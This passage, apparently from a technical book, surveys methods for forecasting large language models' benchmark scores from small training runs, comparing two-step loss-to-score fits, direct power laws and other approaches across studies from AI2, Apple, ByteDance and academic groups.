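In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory, tested a lower-compute version of the method and published its errors on eight benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion and 5 trillion. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3.2% of the smaller target's compute and 1.3% of the larger one's. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest single run in the ladder.

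Both targets read far more text than the 20 tokens per parameter that would make the best use of training compute. Compute alone can't distinguish a small model with a long training run from a large model with a short one, so the first step uses Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with its separate terms for parameters N and tokens D. Here L is the loss on the correct answer's text, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The second step is a logistic curve:

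score = T − H/(1 + e^(−k(L − m)))

T is the highest score the curve allows, H is its height, k is its steepness and m is its midpoint. Bhagia and colleagues fitted every constant separately for each benchmark. For MMLU, for example, they got T = 100%, H = 74 points, k = 4.83 and m = 0.62.

The first step used only the 16 finished models, while the second used about 1,400 checkpoints saved during training. The second step also included an artificial data point with zero loss and a perfect score, which keeps the curve from fitting badly on benchmarks where the small models cover only its lower end.

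The benchmarks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the two ARC sets, HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues), PIQA (everyday physics), Social IQa (social situations) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). On every benchmark, the evaluators ranked the full text of the options. The score errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error in loss, 7B | Error in score, 7B | Error in score, 13B |
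|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 4.3% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 11.7% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.3% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 2,376 | 13.3% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 7.0% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model, but few benchmarks were near the average. Predictions for four benchmarks came within about 2 points, while those for the ARC sets missed by 8 to 11. Chance moves a score on 500 questions by about 2 points, which could account for part of the error on OpenBookQA but is much too small to explain the errors on ARC. The ladder did worst on ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which Meta reported its success.

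### How an error in the loss reaches the score

A logistic curve passes on a small error in the loss in proportion to its slope. If the curve spans H points with steepness k, and the model has completed a fraction q of the climb, a loss error of δ changes the score by about

H × k × q(1 − q) × δ

The product q(1 − q) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 1/4. Suppose a four-option test has a curve that climbs 75 points, from 25% to 100%, with steepness 10, and the loss forecast is off by 0.02:

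| Share of the climb completed | Score | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.5% | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 32.5% | 1.35 points |
| 25% | 44% | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 62.5% | 3.75 points |
| 75% | 81% | 2.8 points |
| 90% | 92.5% | 1.35 points |
| 98% | 98.5% | 0.3 points |

The same loss forecast can therefore give a very accurate score prediction on one benchmark and a poor one on another. An accurate prediction for a model near the top of its curve is weak evidence for the method, because almost any reasonable loss forecast would have led to nearly the same predicted score.

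The ladder's fitted curves vary widely in slope. An error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the predicted score by up to 2.3 points on HellaSwag but by at most 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA. The HellaSwag prediction was accurate despite the steep curve because the loss forecast was almost exact. On CommonsenseQA the loss forecast was off by 11.7%, but the gentle slope limited the final error to 3.1 points.

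The second curve can also be wrong, and its error may add to the first curve's error or cancel it, so a small total error doesn't prove that both steps worked. On ARC Easy, the fitted curve would have put the 7B model's score 4.5% too low even with the correct loss. The forecast loss was too high, which raised the total error to 9.4%. On Social IQa, the two errors had opposite signs, so the complete forecast was off by only 2.0% even though the curve alone was off by 4.7%.

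The loss error on ARC Easy seems to come from the fitted floor. The floor was 0.56 bits per byte, but the 7B model's actual loss was about 0.53, calculated from the published formula and error. The small runs had not determined the floor well enough, which is the weakness Lourie and colleagues found in loss fits generally.

### Choosing what to predict first

The forecaster needs an intermediate measure that is predictable from small runs and closely determines the benchmark score. When Bhagia and colleagues tried alternatives to the loss on the correct answer, they found that these requirements can conflict.

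One alternative measure compares the correct answer with the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer ignores. When its true value for the target models was used, it predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.75%, against 3.6% for the loss. But its values lie in a very narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options per question, guessing corresponds to 0.69 and 83% accuracy to 0.65. Tiny errors in predicting the measure therefore become large errors in predicted accuracy, and the complete MMLU forecasts missed by 9 and 10 points instead of less than 1.

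Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting from the ordinary loss on web text. The average error over the eight benchmarks was 2.0 points for the 7B model and 3.5 for the 13B model, lower than with the loss on the correct answer. Web-text loss was much better on both ARC sets and worse on MMLU, HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. They still recommend the loss on the correct answer, because MMLU and HellaSwag have the most questions and because web text may be a poor guide to unusual subjects. Those reasons are sensible, but the comparison relied on the target models' scores, and someone choosing a measure before those scores exist would not know which benchmarks it suits.

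They found that a forecaster can anticipate larger errors in the second step by checking how much the loss fluctuates over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, the correlation between this fluctuation and the second step's error was 0.82 for the 7B model. Two of the ten, BoolQ and Winogrande, are not in the table above because Bhagia and colleagues left them out of the main test as too noisy. Including them would hardly have changed the average relative error for the 7B model, since the complete forecasts missed by 1.8% on BoolQ and 8.9% on Winogrande.

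When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7B model's compute, the prediction error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12% of the score. Adding larger models to the ladder improved predictions more than training the small ones for longer. The researchers also used the same ladder to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which was trained with nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder run. The errors were larger, but predictions for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were within 3 points.

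The method failed when the models had to choose a lettered option from a list. Small models often guess in this format, so the ladder's results could not be used to fit the second curve. The two target models also started at chance, then improved rapidly on all the benchmarks at once, after about 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B model. A logistic curve could not describe that shape. Bhagia and colleagues got MMLU forecasts within 0.4 points only by fitting the curve to the targets' own checkpoints from after the rapid rise, so they had to wait through about half of the 7B model's training and a quarter of the 13B model's.

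### Apple's direct fit

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple leave out the loss. The earlier discussion of coding covered their HumanEval forecasts, but they used the same formula on twelve benchmarks, including multiple-choice tests, trivia and mathematics. They first rescale each score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1:

Q = (score − chance)/(1 − chance)

They then fit a power law to its negative logarithm:

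−log Q = A/C^α

Suppose α is 0.2 and a model's rescaled score is 20%. Its negative log is 1.61, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that by 10^−0.2, or 0.63. Over three tenfold increases, the score rises from 20% to 36%, 53% and then 67%. On a four-option test, these correspond to raw scores of 40%, 52%, 65% and 75%.

The formula has only two constants and gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Unlike a logistic curve, it is steepest at a rescaled score of 37% (1/e) instead of 50%, and it approaches the top more slowly than it leaves the bottom. Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it matched their data and offer no theory of why scores should follow it.

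They estimate the chance level of a multiple-choice test by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOP, rather than calculating it from the number of options. On ARC Easy this gives 29%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The difference matters for weak models, because a raw score of 30% is five points above 25% but only one point above 29%.

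The study includes 130 training runs, the largest with about 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. For the main test, the researchers used runs with about 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the law to those with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of the larger ones. They then compared it with three other methods:

| Method | Average relative error |
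|---|---|
| Direct power law | 2.0% |
| Broken neural scaling law | 2.7% |
| Two-step fit, logistic second step | 6.4% |
| Two-step fit, straight-line second step | 6.7% |

Krajewski and colleagues describe these as averages over all their benchmarks, but their results for individual benchmarks match the first two averages only when just the two ARC sets, PIQA, HellaSwag and SciQ, another science test, are included. The comparison with two-step fits therefore covers only five multiple-choice tests and omits the benchmarks with written answers, where a direct fit would be most useful. Over all twelve benchmarks, the direct fit's error averaged 4.7%, or about 2 percentage points. It was lowest on SciQ, at 0.6%, and reached 9.7% on GSM8K and 13.4% on LBPP.

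The researchers say the two-step fits had larger errors because the second step amplifies mistakes from the first. They add that the two-step fits often matched the small runs better. But in their own averages, the two-step logistic fit was also less accurate on the small runs, with a typical error of 1.7 points compared with 1.1. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the chosen curves fit the data poorly.

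A direct fit avoids the errors that a second curve would add, but the size of its errors in the score still depends on the slope. A 10% error in −log Q moves a rescaled score of 37% by about 3.7 points, but a score of 95% by only about 0.5 points.

### Broken neural scaling laws

The closest competitor in Apple's tests was the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023 for curves that change direction. On logarithmic axes, it joins several straight pieces with smooth bends, where an ordinary power law has only one. With one bend, the version Krajewski and colleagues used is

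Q = a + b C^(−c₀) (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

When C is far below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve follows a power law with exponent c₀. When C is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and the power-law part adds to or subtracts from the level a.

The broken law needs six constants, compared with two for the direct power law, but its average error over the twelve benchmarks was almost the same, at 5.0% compared with the power law's 4.7%. Each method had the lower error on six benchmarks. The power law's error on GSM8K was 9.7%, compared with 13.9% for the broken law. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the broken law's error was only 0.6%, compared with 3.5% for the power law. The power law's errors generally stayed steadier as the researchers moved the cut-off between small and large runs.

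The data did little to determine the bend in the fitted curves. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted the broken law to all their runs, the break, d, lay beyond the compute of their largest model on every benchmark. The curve for GSM8K also levels off at 152%, an impossible score. Such a curve can still be accurate a short distance beyond the data, since the extra constants let it bend slightly within the observed range. But forecasters can't use it to predict where a break will come if no model has reached it.

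### More tokens, more attempts and lower ceilings

The basic law uses compute alone, so it works only if all the models have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues use

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the usual loss formula without the irreducible-loss term. Its error on held-out runs, which included models trained on 160 tokens per parameter, was 6.4% of the score, or 1.8 points.

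They also extend the law to pass@k:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

In this version α is negative, because −log Q falls as compute rises. With a single attempt, log k is zero and the formula reduces to the original law. The last term lets extra attempts help a stronger model more than a weaker one, which the researchers saw in their HumanEval results. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K, where the exponent for compute rose with the number of attempts. The Apple team fitted the formula to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP with at most 32 attempts. On the remaining data, its predictions were off by 7.9%, or 2.8 points.

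Like OpenAI's coding formula, the basic law has no floor, so it doesn't account for mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Adding a floor E caps the score at e^(−E). On PIQA this reduced the error from 1.9% to 0.3%, with a ceiling at 90% of the way from chance to a perfect score. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, it reduced the error from 7.3% to 1.3%, but with a fitted ceiling of 51%, which Krajewski and colleagues think is unlikely to be correct. A wrong ceiling can improve a short-range forecast by giving the curve the right bend, but it would make a forecast for a much larger model badly wrong.

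### The conditions behind the small errors

As in the HumanEval forecasts, the direct fit left out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. This removes the part of the curve that makes forecasting hard. On a four-option test with α = 0.2, a model that scores 5 points above chance would score only about 1 point above it with a tenth of the compute, which is hard to detect with 1,000 questions. If all the small runs fall below the cut-off, the method can't make a forecast.

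The forecasts also reached only a short way, to at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. With α = 0.2, that much extra compute would raise a rescaled score from 36% to 50%, so the forecasts were not trivial, but they were much easier than one across a factor of 100 or 3,800. Krajewski and colleagues say that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks, and that fits to smaller runs can be brittle.

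The main test used the same data and training recipe throughout. When the researchers trained 44 more models on C4, a collection of web pages, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Scores on eight other benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance and followed a law of the same form, but its constants had to be refitted for the new data. The researchers did not test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, or models trained further after pretraining.

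Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion, finding that predicting accuracy directly from parameters and tokens with one formula was less reliable than using two steps. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted curve did not change with model size. But their formula had seven constants and only 16 finished models to determine them, while the two-step version could use 1,400 checkpoints for its second curve. Apple's formula had two constants and many more finished runs. Both results are consistent with a simpler explanation, that forecasts are less accurate when a formula has too many constants for the data.

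Four benchmarks appear in both studies, and each method did better on two. On ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, the direct fit's errors were 2.4% and 1.3%, compared with 9.4% and 16.9% for the ladder's forecast of the 7B model. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the ladder's errors were 1.4% and 1.0%, compared with 3.7% and 1.9% for the direct fit, even though the ladder's target was about 80 times larger than its largest run. These figures can't settle which method is better because the models, data and extrapolation distances all differ. They do show that two-step prediction can work over a long extrapolation when the loss forecast is good. Neither study tested Apple's two-constant law over a comparable gap.

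The choice between a direct fit and a two-step fit may also depend on the benchmark. A direct fit needs only the scores, so it suits benchmarks that ask for programs or other written answers with more than one correct version. A two-step fit lets a forecaster use data from older models for the second curve, as Meta did, and check which step caused an error.

### Better intermediate measures and shared curves

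Krajewski and colleagues found that the choice of intermediate measure hardly mattered within their data. Logistic curves based on ordinary loss, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score all fitted accuracy closely. A good fit may not hold beyond the data, though, and Patel and colleagues found large differences between measures when extrapolating.

They used checkpoints from one training run of OLMo 3, a later 7-billion-parameter model. For each of ten benchmarks, they fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. They chose the measure for each benchmark from their 80 measures based on worked solutions, by testing how well each one extrapolated within the early checkpoints.

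Forecasts based on the new measures missed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on web-text loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints well, but the loss-based forecast missed by 9.4 points, while the one based on the new measure missed by 0.3. The new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points where the compute-based curve was almost exact.

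This mainly tested the second step, predicting accuracy from the measure. A forecaster would also have to predict the measure's future value. In a separate test on six harder benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the measures to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each measure's range over training. Both tests followed a single model through its training, so it is still unknown whether the same curves would apply across small models and a large one.

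Meta's use of Llama 2 depends on one loss-to-score curve fitting models with different training data. This matters more as developers run short of new text and reuse what they have. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, on repeated text and on mixtures of fresh text and paraphrases. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, all the runs fell on a single curve. The same happened when they replaced accuracy with the loss on reference answers to GSM8K, HumanEval and other tests that were too hard for models of this size.

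For runs like these, a two-step forecast could reuse the second curve and refit only the first, while a direct fit to compute would need new constants. The evidence is narrow because all the text came from one collection or paraphrases of it, the models were small, and an average over five benchmarks can hide differences between them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that training on examples of a task can change scores greatly at equal compute, so a shared curve is less likely when the new data resembles the test.

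The first step also becomes harder when a run reuses text. Qin and colleagues replace D in the loss formula with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η, between 0 and 1, is the value of each compared with a fresh token. This value falls as models grow and as they reuse more text. The researchers fitted the formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. On a curve as steep as HellaSwag's in the OLMo 2 ladder, a loss error of that size could move the forecast score by around 10 points.

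## How often the fits hold across 46 tasks

The forecasts for Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Apple's models covered between one and twelve benchmarks, and some of the forecasters left out noisy tests or runs that scored near chance. A public set of results on 46 tasks gives a better idea of how often such fits work. The average score across many of these tasks follows a simple function of loss, but the scores on most individual tasks do not.

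### A curve for the average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They related each model's loss L on held-out C4 text to its error rate, the share of answers it gets wrong, averaged over a set of tasks:

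error = ε − k e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, and k and γ are fitted constants. If ε and k are both 1 and γ is the length of the answer in tokens, the formula becomes the exact-match formula from the discussion of arithmetic. For the RedPajama models, the fit gave ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715, so lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.5 cuts the average error from 60% to 49%.

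The average covers 17 of the 46 tasks. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points or more above chance. They fitted the curve to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and forecast the error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens. That model took about 20 times as much compute as the six combined. The table shows how far off each forecast was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

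| Training data | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The most accurate prediction of an average was partly luck. Its relative error was 0.05% on an error rate of about 48%, or 0.02 percentage points. Several of the 17 tests are short, one with only 32 questions, so which questions happened to be included would move the average by around 0.6 points.

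Forecasting the error also took more compute than forecasting the loss. Five models that together used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP were enough to predict the loss of a run that used 300 times as much compute to within 0.7%. For the error curve, Gadre and colleagues had to add the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which raised the total to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Without it, the RedPajama forecast of average error was off by 10.6% instead of 0.05%.

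### Eighteen predictable tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the same results task by task. They called a task predictable if its score fell close to a straight line when plotted against some simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in the formula above. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. They sorted the other 28 into five groups.

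| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a simple curve | ARC Easy |
| Inverse | It gets worse | Hindsight neglect, a task about bets |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction | CommonsenseQA |
| Noisy | It improves, with a lot of scatter | Successive scores of 50%, 58%, 52% and 61% |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction | MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems |
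| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply | CS algorithms, a set of short computing exercises |

The CommonsenseQA example is from Lourie and colleagues. The ARC Easy, MathQA and CS algorithms examples match how Gadre and colleagues described their own plots. The noisy scores are invented, and hindsight neglect is not one of the 46 tasks.

### Why both results can be right

An average score can rise smoothly even when the scores on individual tasks jump. Suppose each of 17 tasks jumps by 50 points at a different loss. The average then climbs in 17 steps of about 3 points, which would look like a smooth curve. Averaging also reduces random errors. If forecasts for single tasks missed by 8 points in random directions, the forecast for the average would typically miss by about 2 points. An error shared by all the tasks, such as a wrong loss forecast, would not cancel.

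The choice of tasks probably matters less than the averaging. The 10-point rule removed tasks like MathQA, on which the models were guessing, but kept CommonsenseQA and CS algorithms, which don't improve smoothly either. When Gadre and colleagues averaged over all 46 tasks, the forecast was still within 3% of the true error. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because tasks on which no model improves are easy to forecast. If error stays at 70% on 30 tasks and falls from 70% to 50% on the other 16, the average falls to 63%. A forecast that missed a quarter of that improvement would still be within 3% of the true error.

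An accurate prediction of the average score is useful for comparing training recipes. Gadre and colleagues ranked nine of their larger models by predicted error, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one. The average is much less useful for predicting whether the next model can do a particular task, because very different sets of scores can have the same average.

### How much weight the 39% can bear

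Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cutoffs for their categories, so the count depends on how they read the plots, and another reader might move a few tasks between "noisy" and "predictable". The sample is also small. If the 46 tasks were a random draw from all the tasks one might test, 18 out of 46 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 54%. Some of the tasks also overlap, because the list includes two versions each of HellaSwag, MMLU, simple arithmetic and WinoGender (a test for gender bias).

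Some of the irregularity comes from the tests. Fifteen of the 46 have fewer than 300 questions, and the two WinoGender tests have only 60 each, so chance alone moves a score near 50% by about 6 points. Social IQa had wrong answer labels in the version of the evaluation software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments. A model that understood the questions better could therefore have scored worse. Lourie and colleagues say they set this task aside, but their total of 46 includes it.

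The models were also small. The largest used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and earlier language models still scored at chance on MMLU at 10^22 FLOP. Some of the trendless tasks would presumably start to improve with more compute. That would not necessarily raise the share of predictable tasks, since a task whose scores rose abruptly above chance would move into the breakthrough group, and other tasks would approach saturation.

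The definition of "predictable" excludes S-shaped curves, which Lourie and colleagues consider hard to extrapolate, although the OLMo 2 forecasts used them with some success. But it only requires that a curve fit models that already exist, so a task can meet the definition and still be hard to forecast. On HellaSwag, for example, the scores of models trained on C4 and on RedPajama fall on the same curve when plotted against loss on C4 text, yet the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter model missed by 26% to 82%. With RefinedWeb, adding the 1.4-billion-parameter model to the fit increased the error from 6.5% to 82%. The fit has three constants and only six points, most of them from very small models, so adding one point can change it a lot.

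The 39% is a rough figure for one collection of small models. It is good evidence that irregular curves are common on well-known tests, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the exact percentage a frontier developer would find.

### Changing the validation text or the test

The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, measuring their loss on C4 text and on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code, the C4 models seemed much better, reaching higher scores at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, but switching to code made C4 look better.

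Each comparison used the same models and scores and changed only the horizontal axis. C4 consists of filtered English web pages with little code, while RedPajama includes code. A model trained on C4 therefore has a high loss on code, however well it predicts English text, and its points shift towards the high-loss end of the plot. A two-step forecast can fail in the same way if it applies a loss-to-score curve from one training corpus to another.

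Lourie and colleagues also compared the Gadre results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, whose DataDecide models came up in the discussion of multiple-choice accuracy. They measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4 text, to put both sets of models on one scale. Ten tasks appear in both studies, and on three of them the trends looked different:

- CommonsenseQA changed direction in the Gadre results but followed a clean curve in the DataDecide ones.
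- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the Gadre results and none in the DataDecide ones. The DataDecide models cover too narrow a range of losses for the trend to be visible.
- MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differed.

The two groups ran slightly different tests. Gadre and colleagues used a version of CommonsenseQA with fewer answer options, and the groups also differed in their prompts, the number of solved examples and whether the model saw the options as a list. A forecaster can control all of these, so the comparison is a stronger argument against borrowing a curve from someone else's evaluation than against fitting one's own.

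### Scores that fall before they rise

Tasks on which larger models do worse are the hardest for any fit, because extrapolating from small models predicts a change in the wrong direction. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. Because entrants were searching for these tasks, the contest shows that they exist but not how common they are.

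McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. Larger models may follow memorised text instead of the instructions, for example when asked to end a famous quotation differently. They may copy faulty reasoning from their training data. They may do an easier task instead of the real one, such as answering a question as if the "not" in it were missing. The solved examples in the prompt may also mislead them.

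Hindsight neglect belongs to the last group. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision, given the odds. If someone takes a bet with a 5% chance of winning $10 and a 95% chance of losing $500, and wins, the right answer is still no. But in every solved example in the prompt, the good bets won and the bad ones lost, so the examples also fit the simpler rule that a bet was right if it paid off. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the examples are correctly labelled but misleading.

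The OpenAI report that contains the coding forecast also shows that, among the company's earlier models, larger ones scored lower on this task, but GPT-4 got nearly every item right. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 belongs to the same series as those models. They also had no details of how OpenAI trained it, so something other than scale may have caused the reversal.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides a cleaner test. It evaluated Google's PaLM models on all 11 tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores on six tasks, including hindsight neglect, fell and then rose. Scores on four other tasks fell with scale, and scores on the remaining task rose throughout.

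Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, which medium-sized models learn first. Suppose a test has two options, and a model answers each question by the real rule, by a distractor rule that always gives the wrong answer, or by guessing:

| Model | Real rule | Distractor rule | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Medium | 10% | 60% | 30% | 25% |
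| Large | 80% | 10% | 10% | 85% |

Any curve fitted to the small and medium models would predict a further fall in the score. The model's use of the real rule rises throughout, but a forecaster cannot see this increase because the score combines it with the effect of the distractor. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly.

A continuous metric would not remove the problem. PaLM kept getting worse with scale on four tasks, and one of them, in which the model has to disregard instructions inserted into its input, was scored by loss. The prompt mattered more than the metric, since adding one solved example to it made all four curves flat or U-shaped. The rises were often modest, though, and on some tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

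### Sorting questions by difficulty

If single tasks are hard to fit because they mix questions on which models improve at different speeds, one remedy is to separate the questions before fitting. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance did this in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, using a four-step method to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model's scores from eight small models.

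1. Each small model answers every question 100 times. A question's pass rates, listed from the smallest model to the largest, describe how its difficulty changes with scale.
2. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar lists and sets aside those that fit no group.
3. Each group gets its own curve, y = g + (1 − g)e^(−aC^(−b) − c), where y is the score, C is compute, g is the chance level and c allows for a ceiling below 100%. Groups that barely improve, or whose fitted ceiling is too low, drop out. The rest form the predictable subset.
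4. A smooth curve converts the forecast for that subset into a score for the whole benchmark.

Grouping helps because this formula, like OpenAI's for coding, uses an average of logarithms, which predicts the ordinary average well only when the questions are similarly difficult.

On eight benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and a harder version of MMLU, the forecasts were off by 1.55 points on average and 2.68 at worst. A direct fit with a similar curve was off by 3.10 points on average, and a two-step fit through the loss by 5.29. The forecast for the whole of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, was off by 0.47 points, even though the subset held only 53% of the questions.

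Part of the advantage may come from the fourth step, in which Xu and colleagues set the conversion curve using the scores of existing models. For many tasks these can include outside models about the size of the target, such as Qwen2-72B, which the other methods did not use. The choice of clustering algorithm also made a difference. The next best of the five they tried gave an average error of 2.51 points, and they compared all five on the same 70-billion-parameter model. When they reused the groups for a mixture-of-experts model, the average error was 3.11 points and the worst was 8.11. If every small model always fails a question, its scores are all zero and can't be used to predict when it will become solvable, so the method relies on the conversion curve.

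### Learning the curves from other models

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a chosen formula to forecast how a language model's accuracy will develop. The network was trained on 9,504 accuracy histories of other models, taken from 144 DataDecide runs on 66 tasks. Three of the researchers, Hu, Lourie and Cho, had also written the analysis of the 46 tasks.

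The network predicts a model's accuracy over the last 80% of a training run from its accuracies over the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Its average error on the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss to accuracy. The logistic curves were given the true future loss, so all of their error came from converting loss to accuracy, the second step of a two-step fit.

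However, they did not use the new model's own early accuracies, which seem to matter most. A version of the network given only these accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement. The token probabilities accounted for the rest, while the average probability did not help. The main comparison also lacks a forecast that repeats the last observed accuracy, which would be hard to beat on a task where accuracy stays flat.

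The network did well on models unlike those it had learned from, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a partly different architecture. The logistic curves' error was about four times as high on these models as on new runs of familiar ones. The network also forecast 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had withheld from its training, with a lower error than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. It gives a range with each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

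Hu and colleagues tested the network only on tasks scored by accuracy, and results may differ for written answers. The network also needs data from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting. Its forecasts can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, or which of two to continue. It picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. Forecasting the performance of GPT-4 and Llama 3 was a harder problem, because those forecasts used only data from smaller models.

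## Forecasting across laboratories with a shared capability scale

OpenAI, Meta and AI2 forecast the scores of large models by training small ones in the same way. Forecasters outside these laboratories usually can't do this, because they don't know the training method and couldn't pay for the runs. They have to work from the published scores of finished models, which developers trained on different data and adapted for users in different ways. Thousands of such models exist, but two trained with the same amount of compute can have very different scores.

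### Early fits to published scores

In 2024 David Owen fitted curves to the BIG-bench scores of models from several developers and extrapolated the curves to models with about ten times as much training compute. His forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard missed by about 6 percentage points, while his forecasts for single BIG-bench tasks missed by about 18. Gadre and colleagues also found averages easier to forecast than single tasks, for models they trained themselves.

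Later that year Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected standard benchmark scores for about 100 public models and looked for capability factors, which are weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three factors reproduced nearly all of the variation. Within a model family, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the factors rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

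factor = a log C + b

Each family has its own constants, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. For each harder test, a logistic curve shared by all the families then converts the factors into a score, so a forecaster can fit that curve to many more data points than one developer's models would provide.

### What the better models reach for their compute

Many published models are poor adaptations of good base models, so the average score at a given amount of compute is a poor guide to what a competent developer could achieve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the upper edge of the scores, fitting a curve for each of six benchmarks that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall below. They did not fit the curves to the highest scores because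 every model family contained outliers.

The curve is logistic:

boundary = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve and L is its height. The constant b cannot be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute grows. Zhang and colleagues penalised a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. This pushes the curve up from the middle of the points, where an ordinary fit would run, until only about 2% of the models lie above it.

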